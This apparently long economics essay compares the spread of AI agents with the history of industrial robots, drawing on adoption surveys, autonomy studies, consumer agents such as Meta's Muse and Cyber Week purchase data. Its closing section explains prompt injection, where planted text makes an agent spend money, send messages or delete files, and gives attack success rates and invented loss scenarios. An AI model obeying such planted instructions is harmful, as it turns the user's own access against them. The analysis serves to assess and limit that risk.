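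An industrial robot arm is now a modest purchase. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 per robot. But by an industry rule of thumb, the machinery is only a third of a system's total cost, and installation and integration are the rest.

In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2021) measured what adopting robots cost Danish manufacturers. Denmark imports almost all its robots, so he could identify the buyers from customs records and link them to government data on firms and workers. Buyers spent about $600,000 on robot machinery on average, and around 70% of them bought in only one year. By the rule of thumb that a whole project costs about three times as much as the machinery, the total was about $1.8 million, or 13% of a typical buyer's annual sales.

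Humlum then estimated the cost indirectly. In his model, a firm compares the one-off cost of adopting robots with the extra profit it expects in later years. He searched for the costs that would make the model reproduce how fast Danish firms adopted robots and how much larger the adopters were than other firms. For firms that adopted in 2015, the implied cost was about 25% of annual sales, nearly twice the estimated bill. The difference includes the trouble of reorganising production and anything else that made firms hesitate, so it is only a rough measure of disruption. The robots themselves made up about a sixth of the implied cost.

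That cost fell from 117% of an adopter's annual sales in 1990 to 10% in 2018. Yet only 31% of Danish manufacturers had robots by 2018, almost 30 years after robots arrived in Denmark. The part of the cost common to all firms fell more slowly than hardware prices, which suggests that integration and reorganisation were slowing adoption.

Four years after firms adopted robots, their sales were about 20% higher. Their total pay to production workers was about 20% lower, and their spending on engineers and technicians was about 30% higher.

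*Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1988) suggests that the required return matters as well. Mansfield collected data from random samples of 100 large American firms and 75 Japanese ones, and counted the years from an industry's first use of a robot until half of its major potential users had at least one. The average was about 12 years across ten American industries and 8 years across four Japanese ones. American firms had needed only about 5 years for numerically controlled machine tools, an important forerunner of the robot.

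Mansfield estimated that robots spread faster in Japan than in the United States entirely because Japanese firms started later and could learn from American experience. The two countries differed more in how heavily firms used robots. In 1985 Japanese firms used four to eight times as many robots per 10,000 employees as American firms, depending on the industry. Japanese firms often accepted a 20% return on investment, while American firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. Mansfield calculated that Japanese firms would have used half as many robots, or fewer, if they had applied the American threshold. The difference in required returns led to very different levels of robot use, even though both countries had the same machines and used them in closed settings.

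### Why large firms have most of the robots

A $1.8 million system adds 18 cents to the cost of each door handle if a factory makes ten million of them over the system's life, and $3.60 if it makes half a million. In 2018, Danish manufacturers that had adopted robots were on average 2.61 times as large as those that had not. Humlum's model implies that they would have been about six times as large if every firm had faced the same adoption cost, so size was far from the only influence on adoption.

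The pattern is stronger in the United States. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses a Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms in all sectors, which covered five technologies.

| Technology, 2016–2018 | Share of firms using it | Share of workers at those firms |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 2% | 15.7% |
| AI | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Dedicated equipment | 19.6% | 36.4% |
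| Cloud computing | 34% | 61.8% |
| Specialised software | 40.2% | 64.4% |

The share of workers employed at firms with robots was nearly eight times the share of firms that had them. The same ratio was about four for AI and under two for cloud computing and specialised software. The survey counts everyone at a firm that has a robot, and most of those workers never used one. Firms mainly said they had not adopted more of these technologies because the technology did not apply to their work or cost too much to deploy and integrate.

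Robots are more common among manufacturers than among firms in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found them in 11.1% of the plants in a separate Census survey in 2019, and those plants employed 25.7% of the workers. In 2018, 39.3% of workers in transport equipment were in plants with robots, compared with 3.8% in leather goods. A significant share of firms that answered both surveys gave seemingly conflicting answers, so small differences between such figures mean little.

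### Which parts of the robot's history apply to agents

AI agents don't carry the hardware cost that robots do. A firm can try an agent on a hundred invoices and stop the next day, while the typical Danish manufacturer made one large robot purchase it could not easily undo. Software that doesn't need a machine has also spread faster. Among businesses using AI in 2022, 68% had started in 2021 or 2022, according to the Census Bureau (2025), whereas robots had gained users at a steady rate since 2016.

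AI agents do not need physical order either, because a language model can read an invoice in any layout. But it cannot supply a delivery date that nobody recorded, and when two databases give different addresses for a customer, it may pick the wrong one. Before handing over such work, a firm still has to clean up its records, decide what the agent may change and write down rules that only experienced staff know. This work resembles integration, which made up most of the cost of a robot. If agents had the same cost structure as robots in Denmark, making the models free would cut the total cost by only about a sixth.

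Large firms may benefit for the same reason, since they can spread the preparation over more tasks. Their advantage should be smaller than it was with robots, because software developers can do some of the preparation once for everybody. A clamp made for one door handle is no use to a factory that makes a different handle, but a connector that lets an agent operate a popular accounting program without reading its screens works for every customer of that program. The large number of tools examined in *How are AI agents used?* suggests that much of this shared software already exists.

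In one documented case from 2026, software companies prepared their own workplaces for agents. Many projects now include a text file with instructions for coding agents on how to build the program, which tests to run and which folders to leave alone. Most of the new public repositories that Robbes and colleagues studied, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, had these files. They work roughly like a clamp for a robot, removing variation that the machine would otherwise have to handle.

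An agent file is a text file that takes an hour to write, though. Software was also in much the same position as the car industry in 1961, because programmers already kept every old version of their code and tested each change automatically. They had started doing this for their own reasons, long before agents arrived. Hospitals and insurers have no equivalent for most of their records. The spread of agent files is therefore good evidence that firms will prepare a workplace when that takes little work, but weak evidence that an insurer will rebuild a thirty-year-old claims database.

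Businesses that serve the public can simplify an agent's surroundings, just as owners of closed workplaces can. A household could not rebuild its kitchen for an industrial robot, but an online shop that wants more sales can add a connector that every customer's agent can use, and pay for it out of those sales.

Robots are also becoming more general. The IFR expects AI, better sensors and easier programming to lower the cost of deploying them and allow new uses. Agents are improving faster, which gives firms a reason to delay expensive preparation. In Humlum's model, manufacturers that expect adoption to become cheaper put it off. An insurer that spends two years tidying its claims data for today's agents may find that later agents could have handled the data as it was, but waiting means losing two years of savings.

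## How far agents have spread inside companies

It took almost 30 years for 31% of Danish manufacturers to have robots. Agents have spread much faster among large companies, but most companies still give them small tasks and have a person supervise them closely. Much of the evidence comes from firms that sell AI, advice about AI or software for monitoring it, so it matters whom they asked and what answers they hoped to get.

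### Breadth: how many companies use agents

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best guide to AI use in ordinary American businesses, partly because the bureau has no product to sell. Every two weeks, the survey asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions over the past two weeks. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% did so from December 2025 to May 2026. In May, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. Kent Applied, a healthcare AI consultancy, charts the same data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, where the newest figure is 24.6% of all businesses for the two weeks to 4 October.

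Other surveys report far higher rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents worked for an organisation that regularly uses AI in at least one function.

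Company size explains part of the gap. Most American businesses are small, and the Census rate counts each business once, whatever its size. Weighting businesses by number of employees raises the rate to 32%, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). McKinsey's sample leans heavily towards big companies. 36% of its 1,719 respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

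Survey estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of businesses said yes in late October. In the first half of November the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions", and 17.3% said yes. Hardly any of the additional businesses can have started using AI in the two or three weeks between the surveys.

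Answering McKinsey's survey is also voluntary, and employees whose companies do nothing with AI have little reason to finish a long online questionnaire about it, so the sample probably contains too few of them. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also publish adoption rates. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) keeps those separate from McKinsey's because they cover different populations and use different definitions. The Census figure is a better estimate of how many businesses use AI, while McKinsey's is at best a guide to what large, interested companies do.

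The Census question doesn't separate agents from chatbots, but McKinsey's does, and McKinsey defines an agent much as researchers do. Respondents reported how far their organisation had got with agents in at least one function.

| Stage reached with agents | Revenue of $1 billion or more, 2025 | Same, 2026 | Revenue under $1 billion, 2025 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
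| Piloting | 18% | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| Experimenting | 25% | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| No agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

The share of large organisations with any agents rose only three points, from 70% to 73%. The share scaling agents rose 13 points, but most of that rise matches a fall in the share experimenting, so the change since 2025 has come more from existing users expanding their use than from new users. However, respondents judged for themselves whether they were "scaling", and McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI.

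Large firms have taken up agents before the smallest ones, contrary to the public-first prediction. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the Census results up to October 2026 and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

Part of that lead arises simply because larger companies have more departments. Suppose every department had an independent 5% chance of scaling agents. A company with ten departments would then have a 40% chance of scaling them somewhere, compared with 23% for a company with five, even if both were equally keen. But this can't explain why large organisations made progress in a year when smaller ones did not. Neither survey answers the question for the self-employed, since the Census figures cover only businesses with employees.

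### Depth: how much work companies hand over

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that companies buy and administer centrally. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors. They had records that no outsider has, but OpenAI has an interest in showing growth.

Output, measured in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model produces), grew about sevenfold across all customers between June 2025 and March 2026. Among companies that had joined by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. If the starting total was 100, output rose by almost 300 among those companies and by about 600 overall, so about half of the growth came from existing customers' increased use.

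Nearly all of this output came from ordinary chat and other non-agent tools. Employees mostly used ChatGPT for writing documents, technical work and drafting messages. Technical staff made up only about 11% of weekly users at the average company six months after it joined. Among listed American companies, larger ones were more likely to buy the product, but their employees used it less on average.

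*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) has better evidence on agents because it uses OpenAI's data on Codex. In most job functions at OpenAI's business customers, not everyone used Codex yet, but those who did used it so heavily that it already accounted for a large share of the tokens. Technical staff adopted Codex first and other roles followed, as also happened among OpenAI's own employees between December 2025 and April 2026. Token counts overstate how much work people hand over, because an agent also produces plans, commands and failed attempts.

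The contrast between heavy and light users appears elsewhere. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. According to a later Anthropic study, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week on it, though these users include hobbyists and freelancers as well as employees.

Yu and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used annual reports to measure how deeply companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, use AI. Companies must file these reports with the financial regulator, and the law forbids materially false statements in them. The researchers extracted the paragraphs about AI and had a language model score each company from 1 to 5. For 2025, 11% scored 5, meaning AI was at the core of their strategy and operations. Another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and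 expected a financial return. In 2022, 5% scored 4 or 5.

Technology companies made up about 15% of the sample and two thirds of the companies that scored 5. The scores also combine companies' internal use of AI with AI in their products. Meta scores 5 partly because AI runs through its products, which doesn't show that it uses agents for internal work such as paying suppliers. So 21% is probably too high an estimate of how many large companies rely on AI for internal work, and the share that rely on agents must be lower still.

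Financial results are consistent with this. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. McKinsey would have preferred to report an increase, which makes this result more credible. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

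### Autonomy: how far agents act alone

The best baseline for autonomy is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams with agents in live or pilot use and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses that described live or pilot systems. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

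Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of their agent's steps in advance. One agent, for example, helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each step by itself but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated test environment with automatic checks before any change went live.

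Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through events and online networks connected to the University of California, Berkeley, so the sample leans towards people who follow AI closely. Their funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, and some of the researchers work for IBM or the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Companies that sell agents would benefit more from a finding that agents can work unsupervised, so they are unlikely to have influenced the finding that agents work under tight limits.

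The teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and much stronger models have since replaced them. People still step in often, even in recent deployments. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of a banking software company's own agent system, a person had to steer or correct the work an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two. The company was reporting on its own product, so it had no reason to exaggerate the number.

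Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code covers many more users. The longest runs grew steadily longer in late 2025, without jumps when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were learning to trust the tool and giving it harder work. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, around when the number of users doubled. So many cautious beginners joining at once can make agents look less autonomous, even if nobody has changed their habits.

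Claude Code also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

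Anthropic sampled individual tool calls from other companies' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical, so the longest jobs get the least step-by-step supervision. In software, at least, some companies have given agents the most freedom on the hardest jobs, which counts against the idea that companies will extend autonomy from easy work to hard work as they gain confidence.

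Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because Claude Opus 4.5 could complete some test tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest runs lasted about 42 minutes. The company warns that the first number measures how hard a task is for a person and the second measures how long the model ran. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with internal company data suggests another explanation, that tests make models look more capable than they are in ordinary work. Anthropic also argues that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action. Its finding that experienced users interrupt more often supports that argument, but Anthropic sells agents and would also benefit from looser rules.

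### The fall from 75% to 56%

One widely quoted result suggests that companies have become less willing to let agents act without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a monthly survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said that their company let some changes to live systems go ahead after automated tests, with no human review, or was building towards this within a year. In August, that share fell to 56%, while the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

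Each month VentureBeat surveyed a different group of readers and panel members, who chose to take part. Only 140 people answered in August, and 16% of them worked at companies without autonomous agents, so the headline figure is based on fewer than 120 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say on AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. Plumb points out that the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%, but the buyers also differed between the two months.

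Companies rarely reverse a year's engineering plans in four weeks, so much of the fall probably reflects differences in who answered. The August figures on present practice are more useful than the trend. Among companies with autonomous agents, 32% already allowed specific low-risk agents or changes through without review, and 24% were working towards it. That is much more autonomy than the ten-step agents of 2025 had, though the two surveys asked about different things.

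Companies appear more cautious in surveys about trust than in surveys about plans. Fortune (2025) describes a July 2025 survey of 603 business leaders by Harvard Business Review's research arm, in which 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. The survey's sponsors, Workato and Amazon Web Services, both sell automation tools. A year later, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited their agents to looking things up. Staufer and colleagues require an agent to be able to change things on a computer, so most of these companies would have no agents under their definition.

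### Agents for staff and agents for customers

The closed-first view predicts that companies will use agents on internal systems before letting them deal with the public, and will control customer-facing agents more closely. Pan and colleagues' interviews with developers fit both predictions. Teams said they released agents to their own staff first because errors there do less harm and someone who can spot them is close at hand. They put the tightest limits on agents that face outsiders, which could search only chosen documents, followed fixed sequences of steps and needed a person's approval at critical points.

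Internal agents lead by less than this account suggests. In Pan and colleagues' survey, employees were the main users of 52% of the systems and outside customers of 40%. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, 33% of organisations used agents only internally, 18% only externally and 50% for both, according to APMdigest, so about two thirds already used agents externally. Neither survey asked companies which kind they had deployed first, so the evidence on order comes from the interviews.

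Many companies seem to have launched customer-facing agents too early. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* summarises a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, a company that sells messaging services to businesses. Of the enterprises surveyed, 74% had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, most often because it had exposed customer data. The share was 81% among those with the most developed rules for governing AI, which may have been better at noticing problems or had more agents to withdraw.

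Similarly, in VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI systems before release said at least one agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. In both figures, a company with one failure among fifty agents counts the same as a company where everything failed. There are no matching figures for agents that only staff use, whose failures are less likely to reach anyone outside the company.

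These results fit poorly with the closed-first view if "first" means first real use, because companies gave customers access to agents before the agents were reliable. They support the view on autonomy, because customer-facing agents work under tighter limits and companies have often had to pull them back.

The kind of task explains some of the pattern just as well. In McKinsey's survey, 12% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. No other function was above 9%, and manufacturing was at 3%. The top three are internal functions, which fits the closed-first view. But coding is also unusually easy to check, whereas mistakes by the insurance agents that Pan and colleagues describe show up only later, as financial losses or delays for patients.

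In one case in Anthropic's data, the task seems to matter more than the setting. Claude rated the autonomy of agents from 1 to 10. Agents that made restaurant reservations scored between 3 and 4, while those that sorted incoming customer service requests scored above 6. The sorting agents read text from strangers, but they can work largely alone because a request in the wrong queue does little damage, and the employee who opens it can send it on.

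## How far agents have spread among the public

Many companies had to withdraw their own customer-facing agents. Individuals have also been able to send their own agents to other organisations' websites since January 2025, but few did until September 2026.

### Browser agents and OpenClaw

OpenAI's Operator, which clicked and typed in a web browser for its user, came out in January 2025 for American subscribers paying $200 a month. Perplexity's Comet and ChatGPT's agent mode followed in July. In August, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a test version of an extension that lets Claude operate the Chrome browser. OpenAI released its browser, Atlas, in October.

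Use of agents grew quickly from almost nothing. HUMAN Security, a company that detects bots on its clients' websites, measured an 80-fold rise in traffic from agents in a year. According to its *HUMAN CISOs Guide AI and Agentic Traffic*, 77% of that traffic went to product searches and only 2.3% to checkout pages.

Many people seem to have tried these agents and stopped. During Cyber Week 2025, the shopping period around Black Friday and Cyber Monday, HUMAN Security saw agent traffic peak 28% above its earlier level and return to normal by early December. Akamai, whose network carries traffic for many large websites, found that agent activity then fell in nearly every industry. Agent traffic dipped again in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*. OpenAI has since discontinued Operator, as the marketing agency Seer Interactive (2026)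 notes. But several of these products were expensive or experimental at launch, so low use is weak evidence of low demand.

OpenClaw was free and spread by word of mouth. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It ran on the user's own computer and took orders through WhatsApp, so anyone who could send a message could tell it to move files or run programs. According to *ASTELD*, the project gained 60,000 stars on GitHub within four days of taking its present name on 29 January 2026. In March it passed every other software project on the site in stars, and by late April it had more than 360,000.

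A GitHub star is a one-click bookmark and doesn't show that anyone installed the program. Companies were much less keen on OpenClaw than its stars might suggest, a contrast *ASTELD* treats as a paradox. None of the eight agent platforms the paper compared both ran on the user's own machine and had the level of security a company would require.

OpenClaw's most enthusiastic users were probably ahead of most companies in how much freedom they gave an agent. They let it use their whole computer. Only months earlier, Pan and colleagues had found that most company agents took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in.

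### Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for people with no technical knowledge, in the United States on 8 September 2026. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it books travel, sends emails, fills in forms and shops. Two weeks later it ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. OpenAI announced a rival called "dots" on 29 September (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*).

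Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held six weeks after the launch, reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse and that about 25% of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with Muse, and their average purchase was over $200. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* had earlier reported smaller numbers from Meta's internal data.

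| Measure | People | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Muse a prompt in a week (The Information) | over 3 million | about 0.9% of Americans |
| Used Muse in any way in a week (The Information) | over 4 million | about 1.2% of Americans |
| Had set up Muse by 21 October (Meta) | over 10 million | about 2.6% of Americans and Canadians |
| Used Muse on a given day in October (Meta) | about 2.5 million | about 0.7% of Americans and Canadians |

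About a quarter of weekly users in the internal data gave Muse no prompt, so the number of users depends heavily on how use is defined. Muse sends messages without being asked, and opening one may have counted as use. Meta did not say what it counts as use on a given day. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that downloads passed 20 million by the end of November, but a download is even weaker evidence of use than a star.

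Muse is free for most purposes, and Meta covers the expense of running it. The public-first view relies on this kind of low starting cost for users. Meta told investors that Muse takes a lot of computing power, that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and that its existing business can support the product until then. It plans to charge businesses a fee on the purchases Muse makes. If people use Muse mainly for advice, that fee will bring in little, and Meta would have a reason to limit free use.

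### A closed machine on the open web

Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a design that limits what the agent can do more than what it can read. Each person's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which has its own browser and which nobody else's agent can reach. A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The user asks for something, and Muse searches shops in its browser. It needs no approval for ordinary browsing.
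2. A second agent on the same machine, called Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet. It can block the request or ask the user.
3. Before paying, Muse shows the user what it wants to buy and waits for a yes or no.
4. Link, a digital wallet made by the payments company Stripe, creates a card number that works once, so the shop never gets the user's real one.

Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, and it keeps a log of its actions that the user can read. It stops for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Meta's designers feared that people who had to approve every step would soon approve everything. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that constant approval works for the same reason.

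Muse still works in an open setting, because shops and sellers whom Meta doesn't control write the pages it reads. The one-time card stops a dishonest shop from charging the customer again, but it doesn't help if Muse picks the wrong printer. The customer then has to catch the mistake at the approval step or return the printer. Meta says that Link's purchase protection covers free returns and damaged or lost items on eligible purchases. PPC Land found limits of £250 for returns and £500 for damage or loss on Link's help page, but Muse launched only in the United States, where the cover may differ.

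Meta's design gives millions of individuals versions of logs, restricted access and automatic stops. This weakens one premise of the closed-first view, that these safeguards require an organisation that owns the systems its agent uses. Meta can't supply the remaining safeguard, restoring the earlier state, because the shop owns its records.

### What agents bought in Cyber Week 2026

Forter, which checks online shops' orders for fraud, can see which purchases agents complete. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network in Cyber Week 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. In the seven days to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of agents' orders, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

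Muse's share of traffic was higher. *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security attributed roughly 70% of agents' activity on retail sites to Muse at the peak of Cyber Week. Muse probably makes more requests per order than ChatGPT, because it usually works through a shop's pages as a person would, while ChatGPT can buy through a direct connection to the shop. HUMAN Security warns that its data cover only the sites it protects.

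Agents still made less than 1% of purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese business article, cites Forter for a share of 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. Those shares are hard to reconcile with Forter's average order sizes of $218 for agents and $98 for direct purchases, which suggest that agents' share of value should be larger than their share of transactions. At least one of these numbers must cover a different set of sales, so the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "well under 1%".

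Stripe's total is also small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier.

Stripe's total also helps to interpret Meta's claim about shopping. If a quarter of 10 million people had each made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $500 million in six weeks, or nearly $12 million a day. Stripe recorded about $5 million a day from all agents during the busiest shopping weekend of the year. Some purchases must bypass Stripe, but more likely, most people who "shop" with Muse use it to look for things and rarely buy through it.

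Adobe found that visits to American shops from AI services rose 91% in a year, according to International Business Times, but these are mostly people following a link. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Huxiu argues that AI can change how people choose without ever taking over the payment, because choosing a laptop takes an evening and paying for it takes two minutes.

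Agent orders on Forter's network averaged $509 for travel and $119 for food delivery. That is surprisingly large if, as the public-first view holds, people start by handing over small, refundable purchases. Because Muse asks before it pays, a large order isn't strong evidence of trust. The large orders probably reflect the greater time agents save on purchases that need research. Small orders are common too, with 26% under $50.

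Most shops that sold to agents had changed nothing to accommodate them, whereas mines had to widen roads for driverless trucks and factories had to build clamps for robots. In the week of 7 September, 15% of agents' orders on Forter's network went through the shops' ordinary pages, and the rest went through checkouts that shops had prepared for agents. By the week of 23 November, the share going through ordinary pages had risen to 80%, mostly because of Muse, which launched in between. Some shops block agents, which limits how far agents can spread this way.

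### How well agents handle live websites

Agents were still unreliable on real websites in 2026. Hale (2026) reported a test showing this in September, in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*. Results on GAIA, the web-based test that Rabanser and colleagues used, also suggest this, though GAIA tests agents on answering questions, not on tasks such as filling a shopping basket. Neither test covers models released since the autumn.

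Data from real use can't show how often agents fail at shopping. Forter counts only completed orders, so it misses an agent that gave up at a pop-up window and counts one that ordered the wrong size as a success. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports HUMAN Security's October data, in which 85% of agents' requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout. The checkout share isn't a success rate, because one purchase can involve dozens of requests and many people never meant to buy. But checkout requests doubled that month while all agent traffic grew 2.6 times, so the new users were, if anything, less inclined to let agents buy.

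An approval step makes unreliable agents useful. Suppose an agent finds the right flight four times in five, and its user takes one minute to check a choice that would have taken her twenty minutes to make. She saves fifteen minutes per attempt on average. Skipping the check would save her that minute, but she would book the wrong flight one time in five. With numbers like these, millions of people could use an agent every week and still have good reason to keep the approval step on.

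### How long the delay is

Companies' lead over the public depends on which meaning of "first" applies, as it does for the lead of mines over city streets.

| Meaning of "first" | Companies' lead over the public, agents | Mines' lead over city streets, driverless vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| First real use | a year at most | nearly 13 years |
| Wide use | about 15 months | about two years at most |
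| Deep use | two to three and a half years, if growth continues | not yet closed after 18 years |

OpenAI released Operator to consumers in January 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Code. A few companies were running agents in 2024, so workplaces may have had them shortly before the public did.

Agents reached wide use in companies before they did among the public. McKinsey's 2025 survey found that 27% of large organisations were already scaling agents, while the first personal agent to have 10 million people signed up was Muse, in October 2026. This comparison probably overstates the companies' lead, because a whole firm can count even if only one team uses agents heavily. For driverless vehicles, the equivalent comparison is fleet size. Mines had 2,080 driverless trucks in July 2024, and Waymo had passed that number of cars by September 2026.

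The estimate for deep use is the roughest. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub pull requests in March 2026, and made perhaps 0.4% of online purchases that November. If the purchase share doubled every three months, it would reach 17% in spring 2028, about two years after agents reached that share on GitHub. If it doubled every six months, it would reach 17% in the summer of 2029. Forter saw orders grow sixteenfold in 90 days, much faster than either assumption, but most of that growth came from the arrival of one product. It also could not continue for long, because six more months at that rate would have agents placing every online order.

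The estimate for deep use also compares different tasks. Writing code suits agents best and spending money is among the tasks that suit them least, so part of the two-year gap comes from the difference between coding and buying rather than from who owns the setting. Nearly all the wholesalers and retailers in the PYMNTS survey limit their agents to looking things up, so companies may have no lead over households in using agents to buy things.

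## Attacks, blocked websites and liability: what open settings cost

On the closed-first view, another reason agents still do so little of the public's shopping is that people attack agents in open settings, websites block them, and their mistakes can hurt people who never chose to use them. Agents inside a company mostly avoid these problems.

### Attacks

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text that an agent reads as instructions. The attack can make the agent do anything its owner lets it do, such as spend money, send messages or delete files.

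These attacks now succeed much less often. In tests of coding agents, attackers could adapt their approach and had 200 attempts at each scenario. They succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. These figures come from the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) that Anthropic published with Fable 5 in June, as summarised by Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy.

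Tests from outside the company also show improvement. Anthropic reported that attacks on Mythos 5, Fable 5's sister model, had the lowest success rate yet seen on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a security-testing company. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for the same kind of attack. All these results are for Anthropic's models, and Meta's Muse could do better or worse.

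Even a rate of 0.41% gives a persistent attacker decent odds. If each attempt independently has that chance of working, 200 attempts give a 56% chance of at least one success. At the older rate, the chance would be over 98%. The true figures are probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios. But clustering also means agents running on the same model share weak spots, so a sentence that fools one shopping agent may fool most others that read it.

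Losses from planted instructions depend mainly on what the agent can reach. The three invented cases below assume that one task in a thousand contains a planted instruction and that the rate from the coding tests applies to other work.

| Agent | Loss if an attack succeeds | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Personal agent that shops with a spending limit | $500 | $0.002 |
| Company agent that answers email and can read every customer's records | $5,000,000 | $20.50 |
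| The same company agent, able to read only the sender's records | $2,000 | $0.01 |

Attacks cost the shopper far less than ordinary mistakes such as ordering the wrong ink. For the company agent with full access, they cost more than the $20 of labour saved per back-office task in the earlier example. The share of tasks with planted text is a guess, and it would rise if agents became a profitable target.

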